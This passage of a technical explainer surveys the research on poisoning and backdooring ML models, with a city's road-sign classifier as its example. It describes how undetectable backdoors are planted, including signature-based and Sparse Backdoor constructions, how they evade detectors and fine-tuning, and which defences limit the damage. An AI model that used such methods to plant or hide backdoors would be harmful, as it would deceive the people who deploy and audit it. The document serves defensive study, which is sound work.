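In the proof, the attacker draws poisoned samples from a secret list of images. If clean samples are random draws from all possible images and the list contains one in every thousand of them, the distance between the two distributions is 0.999. But the list is so long that the same image is unlikely to appear twice in the dataset, and without repeats the poisoned dataset looks like a random draw from all possible images. Repeats become likely only when the size of the dataset approaches the square root of the list's length, which explains the square root in the formula.

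The theorem implies that every detector fails for some combination of clean data and attack, but that combination may differ from one detector to another. The theorem's hard case is far from a road camera's data, because nearly all possible arrangements of pixels look like static. The premises also don't require the poison to plant a working backdoor.

Pichler and colleagues also give an example in which the attack does change the classifier. Each sample has two measurements, and the detector checks a single weighted sum of them. An attacker who knows the weights alters half of 150 samples without changing the distribution of that sum, and the detector's test does not detect the change ($p=0.24$). A detector with different weights might well have detected it.

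Restricting the problem makes guarantees possible. A type 2 detector with an error rate of at most $\alpha$ exists whenever

$$N \ >\ \frac{|\mathcal X|^2}{2\gamma^2(1-\beta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal X|}{\alpha}$$

It compares how often each value occurs with how often it should occur. For a sensor that can report only ten different values, again with $\beta=0.001$, the guaranteed error rate is 0.1 per cent when there are 50,000 readings and 10 per cent of them are poisoned. If only 0.1 per cent are poisoned, the formula requires about 265 million readings to guarantee an error rate of even 10 per cent. Simple sensors are therefore easier to protect than cameras, provided that the poison is not too rare.

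Trusted data also becomes useful again if the range of attacks is restricted. Pichler and colleagues prove that if a detector can learn from clean samples to recognise every allowed kind of poisoned dataset, a type 1 detector with enough clean samples does almost as well as a type 3 detector. *RPP* starts from a narrower premise and guarantees detection of a poisoned image only if the trigger exceeds a certain size and adding noise to the image makes the model less confident of the attacker's label.

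Experiments cannot fill this gap by testing every attack. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) proposes a detector that compares a supplier's model with a pool of reference models. The paper acknowledges that the range of possible backdoors and adaptive attacks is open-ended, so a better attack may still appear.

### Detecting an attack by its effect

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. It proves that any effective poisoning of a dataset can be detected with better odds than guessing, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power.

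Their Conformal Separability Test compares the labels that two models consider plausible for the same input:

1. Train one model on data known to be clean and another on the suspect data.
2. For each possible label, compute a $p$ value from each model, in the same way as for a conformal threshold. A low value means that the label fits the input worse than nearly all the examples fit their own labels.
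3. For each label, keep the smaller of the two $p$ values.
4. Take the largest of the values kept, and flag the input if it is at most $\varepsilon$.

A flag means that no label is plausible under both models. The table shows invented $p$ values for two signs and omits all other labels because their values are close to zero.

| Input | Label | Clean model | Suspect model | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
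| Ordinary stop sign | Stop | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| | Speed limit | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Stickered stop sign | Stop | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| | Speed limit | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.01 |

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, the test passes the ordinary sign because its largest value is 0.55 and flags the stickered sign because its largest value is 0.02.

If both datasets are clean, the test rarely flags a clean input. Each model gives the true label a $p$ value of $\varepsilon = 0.05$ or less at most 5 per cent of the time. Esfandiari and colleagues conclude that the test flags at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^2$ of clean inputs, or 9.75 per cent. This calculation relies on the two results being independent, which they are not in general when both models assess the same input. Without that assumption, the limit rises only to 10 per cent.

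The other half of the theorem follows almost directly from the definition of an effective attack. For some cut-off $r$, the clean data must make the attacker's label implausible for the triggered input, with a $p$ value below $r$, while the poisoned data must make it the only label with a $p$ value above $r$. No label can then have a $p$ value above $r$ in both models, so the test flags the input if $\varepsilon$ is at least $r$.

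Both theorems can be true because their premises differ.

| | Pichler and colleagues | Esfandiari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks covered | Any poison whose distribution differs enough from the clean one | Only poison that changes which labels are plausible for the triggered input |
| What the detector judges | A whole dataset or model, with no trigger to go by | An input that carries the trigger |
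| Clean reference | Exact knowledge of the clean distribution | A dataset known to be clean |
| Premise about the samples | Independent draws from one distribution | Clean samples whose order does not matter |

The second row matters most to the city. The test can detect an unknown trigger when it appears, but does not search for one. The city could therefore run both models on the images its cameras take in daily use and send any that the test flags to a person.

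The test would help even against clean-label poison. Both models' predictions match the correct label of a poisoned speed-limit sign during training, but they differ later, when a stop sign carries the pattern. Esfandiari and colleagues tried the test on Witches' Brew, an attack that slightly alters training images so that the model misclassifies one particular unaltered image. In 100 pairs of models, the attack succeeded 35 per cent of the time, and the test had a miss rate of 9 per cent and a false positive rate of 3 per cent. They ran the test on the targeted image, which a real defender would not know in advance.

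With ordinary triggers and 1 per cent of the data poisoned, the test missed 1.4 per cent of triggered CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of clean ones. For German traffic signs, the figures were 1.7 and 0 per cent. However, the clean reference in these experiments was the whole training set from before the attack. A city that had both versions could find the altered images by comparing the files.

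With a smaller trusted set, the clean model would be less certain, and more labels would count as plausible. If the attacker's label were among them, the attack would no longer count as effective under the definition, so the guarantee would not apply, even if the stickers still fooled the deployed model. Esfandiari and colleagues do not know how much clean data the test needs.

### When the trigger is a natural feature

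Some backdoors are hard to define. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and left the labels unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The altered pictures did show cats with hats, so their labels were still correct. A dataset that nobody had tampered with could have contained the same pictures, and a model trained on it would have learned the same rule.

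An attacker may not need to poison any data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which antlers made a CIFAR-10 model classify images as "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of injected backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

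They conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a trigger from any other feature. Existing defences all make such assumptions, and attackers can violate each of them. Defences that search a network's features for a separate group fail against adaptive poisoning. Those that assume a limit on the trigger's size or shape do not cover the hat. The assumption that poison does not help a model classify clean data can fail for clean-label attacks. Other defences assume that every useful feature appears in more images than the attacker can alter, which is untrue of rare road signs.

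Using a trusted set also assumes that a feature is suspicious if the uploads give it a meaning that the trusted images do not. Suppose the city adds a new blue plate beneath its speed-limit signs after photographing the trusted set. The uploads will teach a model to associate blue plates with speed limits, just as an attacker's images might. The images alone don't show whether an attacker or the roads department put the plates there, but the city can find out by checking its records or visiting the site. If the trusted photographs already contain such an association by accident, the clean model will learn it too, and the comparison will not reveal it.

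Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more example of it improves the model's output on other examples that have it. If $g(k)$ is the average output after training with $k$ such examples, the strength is

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

In one demonstration, they put a red square on 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and estimated $g$ from 100,000 models, each trained on a random half of the data. They argue that if some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better backdoor, so there would be no basis for a detector to single out the attacker's feature first.

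That reasoning is sound if the aim is to find whatever could most easily be used to manipulate the model. But a clean dataset also has a strongest feature, and the model may need it to recognise a rare sign. An attacker who needs only moderate success can choose a weaker trigger. Esfandiari and colleagues note that the version of the algorithm with a guarantee can take exponential time.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

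The limits described so far arise because the defender doesn't know what to look for. An attacker who supplies the finished model can use cryptography to hide a backdoor even from someone who knows how the attack works. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives two constructions.

The first uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The supplier adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. If tiny details of an input form a valid signature, the check overrides the classifier's answer. A buyer who can only query the model will never find such an input, assuming secure signatures exist. A buyer who reads the weights might notice the signature check, but still could not produce a new input that activates it, even after seeing some that do.

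The second construction hides the backdoor even from a buyer who has the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of random weights, where training adjusts only the output layer. The supplier follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data but replaces the random weights with ones that contain a secret pattern. Distinguishing these from truly random weights would require solving a lattice problem of the kind some modern encryption relies on. This backdoor is easier to copy than the first because its trigger is the same change to every input, so anyone who has one triggered input and its original can work out the trigger.

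Neither construction hides a backdoor in the weights of the deep networks people normally use. A later method by Kalavasis and colleagues applies to any network but needs a cryptographic technique that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) works towards a stronger form of hiding that would hold however much computing power the buyer has.

In May 2026, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the idea to trained image classifiers with an attack called Sparse Backdoor. It changes some of the weights in the network's final layers. Let $w$ be the original weights that lead to one neuron. The proof compares two altered versions:

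$$w_{\text{clean}}=w+\eta,\qquad w_{\text{backdoored}}=w+\eta+\xi s$$

Here $\eta$ is random noise that is equally strong in every direction, $s$ is a secret direction with only a few non-zero entries, and $\xi$ is a random number. The noise is small enough to leave the clean model's answers almost unchanged. The extra term $\xi s$ carries the backdoor.

After subtracting $w$ and rescaling, the detector has to decide whether a set of vectors varies equally in all directions or slightly more along one secret, sparse direction:

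$$\mathcal N(0,I)\quad\text{or}\quad \mathcal N(0,\,I+\theta ss^{\top})$$

$I$ stands for equal variation in all directions, and $\theta$ is the strength of the extra variation relative to the noise. This is the Sparse PCA detection problem. If 22 of 512 entries are non-zero, there are about $10^{38}$ possible sets of positions. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can solve the problem when $\theta$ is small enough, but this is an unproved assumption.

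The original weights $w$ would not help a buyer detect the backdoor, because the proof already treats them as known. The buyer could see that someone had changed the model, but not whether they had added only noise or noise with a backdoor. Comparing the weights with those of clean fine-tuned models, as Khilar does for language models, can therefore detect ordinary backdoors and still miss this one.

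The attack worked less well in practice than the theorem might suggest. Each cell in the table below gives the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points, then the attack success rate in per cent, both averaged over ten runs.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 6.1 / 99.5 | 5.9 / 75.5 | 7.9 / 75.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 8.5 / 93.5 | 9.1 / 80.4 | 7.0 / 60.8 |
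| Vision transformer | 0.2 / 99.6 | 1.4 / 95.5 | 0.4 / 70.8 |

The largest loss, 9.1 points, is above the range of 1.5 to 8 points given in the paper's abstract. On traffic signs, the success rate varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points. The trigger for the small network on house numbers also worked on the clean model 28.6 per cent of the time, so some of the successes are not due to the backdoor.

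Choudhary and colleagues ran three published detectors on the backdoored models and on clean models with the same kind of noise. They measured each detector's distinguishing advantage, the absolute difference between its detection rate and its false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a useless one. The advantage averaged 0.12 and reached 0.50 in two cases. In one of those, the detector flagged 90 per cent of backdoored models and 40 per cent of clean ones. With only ten models of each kind per case, chance could produce sizeable differences.

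Measuring accuracy would have been a better test for some of these models. On house numbers, the noisy but clean ResNet-18 models averaged 94.3 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, while the backdoored ones averaged 85.2 per cent. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect could have rejected most of the backdoored models. This is consistent with the theorem, which only proves that the advantage of any efficient test shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider and gives no figure for a network of a particular size. The test would be much less useful for the vision transformers, because they lost very little accuracy.

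### Attackers who contribute only data or updates

These proofs concern attackers who write the model's weights or control the randomness of its training. They apply directly if the city buys its classifier or starts federated training from a downloaded model. An attacker who only uploads images has no such control, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not meet their strongest definition of undetectability.

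In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a related result for attackers who teach a model its hidden rule only through the labels of poisoned data. The attack works only if training learns the rule from those examples, so a defender with the same number of examples, correctly marked as triggered or not, can run the same training and recover the rule about as accurately. The attacker therefore cannot use labels to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

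Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of rule that depended on a secret key. When the key was simple enough to learn, the attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the key made the rule cryptographically hard, neither rose above chance.

The theorem is about working out the rule from triggered examples, not detecting that a backdoor exists, so it does not help a defender who has no such examples. The city would first have to find enough poisoned images, for instance after an incident. The theorem also does not cover attacks in which the attacker optimises the poisoned images themselves, as in many clean-label attacks.

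Kaneko's theorem does not cover a hostile camera in federated learning, because the camera can send any update. Sparse Backdoor requires control of the final weights, which the camera lacks because the server averages its update with others and continues training. The hardness result of Wang and colleagues for edge-case backdoors does not settle whether the server can detect the backdoor, since it concerns checking arbitrary networks and not the updates that a particular server receives.

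## Limiting the harm of what screening misses

Some poison will get past any screen, either because it resembles clean data or because no efficient test could find it. The city can limit the damage without recognising the poison by restricting how much any one camera can change the model and by making changes easy to undo.

### Clipping updates

Clipping sets a maximum length $M$ for updates. The server leaves shorter updates alone and shrinks longer ones to length $M$ before averaging. With $m$ equally weighted devices in a round, the new model is

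$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \lVert\Delta_k\rVert/M)}$$

One device can therefore move the model by at most $M/m$ per round. With a limit of 3 and 30 devices, that is 0.1.

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* tested a limit on the length of each update, using handwritten digits from 3,383 people and one attacker among the 30 devices in every round. The attacker knew the limit and tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. It affected few honest updates, since 90 per cent of them were shorter than 2 in most rounds. A limit of 5 did not stop the attack by itself, but it helped when the server also added a little random noise to the model.

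Bagdasaryan and colleagues, however, found that clipping and noise strong enough to stop their backdoor also greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (2023) reports that clipping works less well against triggers than against simple label changes, because a trigger has little effect on an update's length. Clipping helped only a little in the *BackFed* tests with randomly selected attackers. Even strong differential privacy did not stop the backdoor in Tusar and Sazid's tests.

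Clipping is still worth using because it adds almost no overhead and defeats attacks that depend on one enormous update. But with secure aggregation, the server cannot measure individual updates, so each device would have to prove cryptographically that its update is small enough. In 2019, researchers were still looking for an efficient way to do this.

### Separate models that vote

Clipping cannot guarantee that the model will classify a particular sign correctly. A vote among separately trained models can guarantee that a limited number of hostile devices won't change the result. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FLCert*, describe the following procedure:

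1. Use a hash function, which turns each device's permanent ID into an apparently random number, to assign every device to one of $N$ groups.
2. Train a separate model in each group, with any federated method.
3. Have all $N$ models classify each new image, and choose the label with the most votes. If there is a tie, choose the label that comes first in a fixed order.

Suppose 100 models classify an image, and 70 vote "stop" and 30 "speed limit". Each corrupted group can move at most one vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which narrows the gap by 2. The gap is 40, so an attacker needs 20 corrupted groups to reach a tie, and 19 cannot change the result whatever they do. In general, if the top two labels have $n_1$ and $n_2$ votes, $m$ hostile devices cannot change the result when

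$$n_1-n_2 \ \ge\ 2m+1$$

A gap of $2m$ is enough if ties go to the leading label. The calculation also holds for stickered signs, because models from clean groups have not learned the attacker's rule.

With 1,000 devices in 500 groups, Cao and colleagues certified that at least 81 per cent of handwritten test digits would be classified correctly under any attack by 100 hostile devices. The data were evenly distributed, which made the task easier, but each group had only about two devices to learn from.

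An earlier version, *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021), draws overlapping groups at random. The city's 500 cameras could form about 255 billion groups of five. The server could train models for only a sample of these, so the guarantee would hold with high probability rather than with certainty.

If the city split its cameras into 100 separate groups, each model would learn from about five cameras. If only ten cameras photograph a rare sign, at most ten models can learn it, and the other 90 may outvote them. The city would also have to run all 100 models on every image.

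The guarantee depends on the number of hostile devices, so it fails if an attacker can register them easily. Cao and colleagues point out that one powerful computer can simulate many smartphones. If devices are assigned to groups at random, an attacker in the 70-to-30 vote would need about 22 fake registrations, on average, to reach 20 groups. Clipping has the same weakness, because every fake device can move the model by the permitted amount. The city can refuse any camera it did not install, but the operator of a public phone app usually has no list of trusted devices to check against.

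A software flaw shared by many real cameras could have the same effect as fake registrations. The city could limit the harm by assigning cameras of the same type to the same few groups instead of spreading them across all 100.

### Proving what a device ran

A device can also prove that it followed instructions. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy*, do this with stateful proofs of execution. Their method uses TrustZone-M, a protected area available on many cheap ARM processors, which ordinary software on the device cannot alter. The protected area holds a secret signing key, and the device produces proofs in three stages:

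1. **Setup.** The device proves that its training set is empty.
2. **Collection.** For each reading, the device proves that the expected code read the sensor and added the result to the training set. The protected area stores a hash of the set, which serves as a short fingerprint.
3. **Training.** The protected area checks the training set against the fingerprint. After training, it signs a record of the device's program code, the server's request and the resulting update.

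If anyone changes the data between stages, the fingerprint no longer matches and the device cannot produce a valid proof. The server checks the signature against the code it expects, without seeing the readings. An attacker who controls the device's ordinary software therefore cannot edit stored data or submit an invented update without being caught. Simulated devices also fail this check because they have no valid key, but an attacker could still buy real devices.

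Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes tested the method on a small board with 256 kilobytes of memory, training a network to forecast electricity use from 120 hourly readings. The protected code used 17.5 kilobytes of storage. Producing a proof added about 0.6 seconds, less than 3 per cent of a 23-second training run but about a fifth of the 3-second run in the forecasting test. The server could process results from 500 devices in under a second. The forecasting network had a single layer of eight neurons, and an image classifier would need far more memory. The basic version also blocks all other tasks while the approved code runs, which could be a problem for a camera that has to keep working.

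The proof cannot show that nobody tampered with the scene the sensor recorded. If someone puts a sticker on a stop sign, the camera photographs the altered sign, runs the correct code and produces a valid proof. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes exclude such attacks, along with physical tampering with the device, and suggest combining their method with aggregation rules that limit the influence of hostile devices. They also assume that the approved code has no exploitable bugs.

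A proof that a camera ran the right code also does not show that a road sign's label is correct, because the label comes from a person or another model. In electricity forecasting, by contrast, the correct answer is a later reading from the same meter.

### Delaying, voting over time and rolling back

Limits based on time can work even when an attacker controls an unlimited number of devices. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, measure an attack by how long before the end of data collection it began and how long it lasted. They assume that attackers cannot falsify the date the server first received each sample.

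The simplest way to limit the harm is to delay training on new images. If the city trains only on images that arrived at least 60 days ago, an attack discovered within 60 days of its start has not yet affected the model, however many images the attacker sent. The delay gives the city time to run slow screens and visit sites, though it does not itself remove any poison. The drawback is that the model learns about new signs two months late.

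A delay is harder to enforce in federated learning. The server cannot check how old a camera's images are, and an update it holds back for two months no longer fits the current model.

Wang and Feizi propose that the server train a new model each month on the last $n$ months of data and let the latest $k$ models vote on every input. An attack that began $\tau$ months ago can affect at most $\tau$ of these models. Suppose 12 models vote and an attack began two months ago. If the ten older models vote 8 to 2 for "stop", then "stop" wins by at least 8 to 4, however the two newer models vote.

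An attack that lasted $\tau$ months can affect at most $\tau+n-1$ models, even if it ended some time ago, because each month's data goes into $n$ models. If each model learns from three months of data, a two-month attack can affect four models.

This vote also slows learning. If each of the 12 models is trained on a single month and the older ones all give a new sign the same wrong label, the correct label takes seven months to win the vote. Such changes can be common in real data. Wang and Feizi tested on news headlines from 71 months and 41 categories, and most categories appeared in only some of the months.

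Dated copies of the model, or checkpoints, let the city undo an attack that got through. At 10 megabytes per copy, a year of daily copies would take less than 4 gigabytes. The city should record which images or updates went into each copy. If it traces the first poisoned image to 10 March, it can restore the copy from 9 March and retrain without the attacker's images. But if the attack actually began in February, the restored model may still contain the backdoor.

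Federated training is harder to undo. The server has to restore a copy of the model from before the poisoning and repeat the later rounds without the hostile cameras. Subtracting the hostile updates from the current model is not enough, because honest cameras computed their later updates from a model that was already poisoned. Some honest cameras may have deleted the images needed to repeat those rounds.

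### Fine-tuning and pruning

A buyer of a finished model may have neither a clean checkpoint nor the data to retrain the model. Fine-tuning and pruning are two repairs that take less work than retraining. Fine-tuning continues training on a small set of clean images, and pruning removes neurons whose behavior looks suspicious or that clean images rarely activate.

Training on clean images and pruning idle neurons can both leave a backdoor in place. Clean images do not contain the trigger, so training on them may barely change the weights that respond to it. Pruning relies on the conjecture that backdoors use a network's spare capacity. An attacker who makes the network represent triggered images much like ordinary ones, as Tan and Shokri did, probably leaves fewer idle backdoor neurons to prune.

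In May 2026, Choudhary and colleagues tested fine-tuning as a defence against their Sparse Backdoor. They trained the backdoored models for 20 passes over 1 per cent of the training data, which is 500 images for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed at 99 per cent or higher for the small convolutional network and the vision transformer. On German traffic signs, the rate for ResNet-18 fell from 60.8 to 21.9 per cent. They conclude that fine-tuning is unreliable as the only defence.

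Sparse Backdoor is written directly into a model's weights, so these results may not apply to backdoors learned from poisoned data. But Hu and colleagues studied a language-model backdoor that was learned from poisoned data, and it remained after extensive clean training. Fine-tuning was more useful in Fenaux and colleagues' tests, where it helped several screens withstand attacks that had defeated those screens when used alone.

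### Removal without detection

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor, with a mathematical guarantee, without detecting it first. They compare this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see.

Their method builds on an older way to correct faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers that wrap around at some maximum, but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To find $x+y$, choose a random number $u$ and have the program compute

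$$(x+u)+(y-u)$$

in three steps. The random number cancels out. If the errors are independent, all three steps are correct about 61 per cent of the time. After 101 attempts with different random numbers, the most common answer is wrong at most about 1 per cent of the time. An attacker gains almost nothing by corrupting the program's answer for one particular $x$ and $y$, because the user hardly ever asks for that sum directly.

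The same idea can protect a model that predicts a number, if the true relationship between input and output is close to linear. For a suspect input, the defender picks two random, ordinary inputs that lie on a straight line with it, then extrapolates from the model's predictions for those two to estimate the output for the suspect input. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median estimate. The model never processes the suspect input, so a trigger in it has no effect.

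Extending the line magnifies the model's errors, so the model must be more accurate than the result needs to be. With $n$ input values, keeping the error in the result to at most $\delta$ requires the model's error to be at most $\delta/(20n)$ on most ordinary inputs. With 100 values, that limit is 2,000 times smaller than $\delta$.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove results for polynomials and for certain yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. All of these results depend on assumptions about the true labels and the distribution of inputs, and none covers photographs of road signs. If the labels have no structure to exploit, removing a backdoor this way takes about as much data as training a new model.

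Averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of an image does not provide the same guarantee. An attacker can corrupt the answers for all those copies too, and small pixel changes do not remove a sticker from a stop sign.

### What to do after a flag

Many flags are false alarms, so the city should treat each one as a reason to investigate:

1. **Quarantine.** Keep a flagged image out of training, a flagged camera's updates out of the average, and a flagged model out of service. Use the last trusted model in the meantime. Do not delete anything, because the flagged material is evidence.
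2. **Inspect.** Compare a flagged image with a new photograph of the same sign, since people often miss altered pixels. Check a flagged camera's software, lens and surroundings. Test a flagged model on trusted images, with and without any suspected trigger.
3. **Trace.** Search for similar images and for other affected cameras with the same supplier or software, and find the earliest date of the attack. Blocking one known trigger may not be enough, because the attacker's rule may accept many others. Kaneko suggests learning the rule itself from confirmed examples. In his experiments, examples labelled by an existing trigger-search method could also work, but more complex rules required more of them.
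4. **Roll back.** Shut out the attacker first, or the poison will return. Then restore a model from before the earliest known date, retrain it without the affected data, and test it before use.
5. **Add the verified cases.** Put confirmed clean images in the trusted set, where they help to prevent the same false alarm. Store confirmed poison separately, as examples for methods such as SAGE. Reserve some of both for testing the next version of the screen.
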